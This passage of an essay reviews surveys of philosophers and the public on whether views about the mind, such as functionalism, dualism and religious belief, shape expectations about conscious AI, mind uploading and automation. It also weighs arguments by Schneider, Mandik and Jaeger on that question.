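Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness among philosophers, but about twice as many thought uploading means death as thought it means survival. More of them expected conscious AI than accepted functionalism, so presumably some expected it for another reason.

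Bourget and Chalmers also measured the correlation between answers, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect match. Believing that people survive uploading had a correlation of 0.36 with attributing consciousness to AI systems, and 0.65 with believing that people survive a teletransporter, an imaginary device that destroys your body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. The duplicate has an ordinary human brain, so someone can think the traveller survives without believing that computers can have minds. Philosophers' opinions about uploading seem to depend at least as much on what they think it takes to remain the same person as on whether they think a computer can be conscious.

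These figures don't show which belief came first. Someone might accept functionalism and infer that uploading works, or might find uploading plausible and become a functionalist for that reason. A general liking for science and technology could also encourage both beliefs. The figures are also subject to selection bias, since most participants answered the questions in the table by choice, after a compulsory set. Correcting for gender and field of specialisation changed the results on uploading and future AI by less than three percentage points, but Bourget and Chalmers think other biases probably remain. None of their 100 questions was about what computers will do to jobs, courts or churches, so the survey can't show whether functionalists expect more disruption than dualists do.

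### What the public expects

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), cited by Caviola and Saad, surveyed AI researchers and members of the US public. In both groups, the median estimate was an even chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2050. The survey defined subjective experience and intelligence as separate capacities, so this result is not a forecast of how capable machines will be.

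Many people seem to think it matters what a mind is made of. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes research in which people read about a "digital human" with the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. They attributed only about half as much sentience to it as to the biological human. Either they rejected the description or they couldn't clearly imagine such a being. The essay suggests that these views may change, perhaps quickly, once people meet more humanlike AI systems.

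*World-making for a future with sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) is the study closest to the question about expectations. It used US survey data from 2021 and 2023, with 2,401 participants, to look for characteristics that predicted people's answers to six forecasts about a future with sentient AI. Answers to all six differed systematically with people's political views, how much mind they attributed to AI, and how much they tended to see human qualities in non-human things. Techno-animism, roughly the belief that technology can have a spirit, predicted answers to five.

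This is evidence that expectations about AI are correlated with beliefs about minds, but those beliefs are mainly about machines. A person who thinks that a chatbot has feelings might believe that chatbots and humans both have souls, rather than that humans are algorithms. It is also unclear which belief influences the other. People might expect sentient AI because they attribute a mind to today's AI, or they might read more into what a chatbot writes because they already expect sentient AI.

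Religious belief gives a more indirect test, since people who believe in an immortal soul have a strong reason to reject the algorithmic view. If rejecting it made people expect little from AI, these believers should worry little about it. *God or the Machine?*, which reports surveys of 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious people in the United States, found that the more religious people were, the more negative their attitudes to AI. The measures included anxiety about AI and seeing it as a threat. People can dislike a technology without expecting it to succeed, but they rarely feel threatened by a machine they think will never do much.

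People may also revise their view of human nature because of what they expect machines to do. Esade's *The invisible shift* reports research by Adam Waytz which found that people who feel threatened by automation tend to emphasise human creativity over technical and even social skills. If computers are taking over calculation, it is comforting to think that calculation was never the important part of being human.

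Questionnaires may not capture what people believe about minds, either. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (2025) reports experiments in which participants sorted words for the body and the mind, with each category sharing a response with an attribute such as "solid" or "airy". Participants found the task easier when mind words shared a response with "airy" than with "solid", even if they said they were physicalists. A researcher who compared physicalists' forecasts with dualists' might therefore be comparing people whose tacit views are much the same.

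People can also expect large changes from a technology without having any theory of the mind. Television, for example, changed how people spend their evenings, and this didn't depend on anyone believing that television could think. SSRS's *Public views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports a poll of 1,005 US adults in which more than half expected AI to have significant effects on key human capacities and behaviour within ten years.

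### Whether metaphysics drives the forecasts

Schneider and Mandik make the strongest case that the philosophy of mind will affect what people do with technology. They imagine someone who adds an internet connection to their retina in 2025, then extra memory circuits, then other enhancements, until by 2250 they consist entirely of silicon. If silicon can't support consciousness, or if so many changes produce a different person, the enhancements have killed the original one. A cautious person would therefore refuse such enhancements until someone confirms that consciousness survives them. Others may show what Mandik calls "metaphysical daring" and bet that it does.

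Mandik points out that people who dare to upload might have an evolutionary advantage, because they would make backup copies of themselves. Suppose one person uploads, and every copy makes another copy each year. After ten years there are 1,024, which is more than a village of 1,000 cautious people, even if none of the copies has any conscious experience. The number of uploads would therefore depend on what people believe about minds, but whether anyone has survived depends on whether that belief is true. Harari made a similar point about Dataism.

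This argument is convincing for decisions people make for themselves, where a mistake about consciousness could be fatal. It applies much less to an employer, who can buy accounting software without deciding whether computers can be conscious. Even for enhancement, philosophy may have less effect than Schneider and Mandik hope. They write that it is hard to imagine people in mainstream society refusing better health, greater intelligence and a much longer life. If they are right, many people will accept enhancements without settling the philosophical question.

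Some critics think metaphysics already has too much influence. Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, calls computational functionalism a dogmatic belief system that no experiment could test, even in principle, and says it feeds speculation about AGI, superintelligence and conscious algorithms. Like Lerchner, he blames the abstraction fallacy. He also says uploading makes sense only if computational functionalism is true, because a mind can't move to a computer unless it can be separated from its original material.

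Jaeger is right that uploading relies on a large philosophical assumption, and people who sell uploading as a route to immortality ought to say so. But he goes too far in calling the assumption untestable. Psychologists can test whether people learn by the procedures that computational models describe, although such tests may never settle whether computation is enough for experience. Jaeger himself challenges defenders of neuron replacement to "do the swaps", which suggests he thinks an experiment would be relevant. If no experiment could provide evidence either way, his own confident claim that the view is false would be untestable too.

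The charge is weaker still against forecasts of capable machines. METR's trend uses records of completed tasks, and Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour in his argument for superintelligence. Schneider and Mandik cite a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. None of these forecasts requires the machines to have minds. A researcher's belief that the brain is a computer might still have drawn her to the field and made her too optimistic. That would be a good reason to check her estimates carefully, but it wouldn't make them wrong.

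There is little evidence that people's views of the human mind cause their expectations about AI. The surveys mostly asked about consciousness rather than work, and they measured only correlations between beliefs people already held. To test for causation, researchers could give half of a large group a good argument that minds are algorithms and the other half a good argument that they are not, then ask everyone to estimate the chances of automation and of survival by uploading. Uploading depends on minds being algorithms much more than automation does, so it would be reasonable for the two halves to differ a lot about uploading and hardly at all about automation. An equally large difference about automation would mean that the arguments had changed people's forecasts without giving them much reason to change them.
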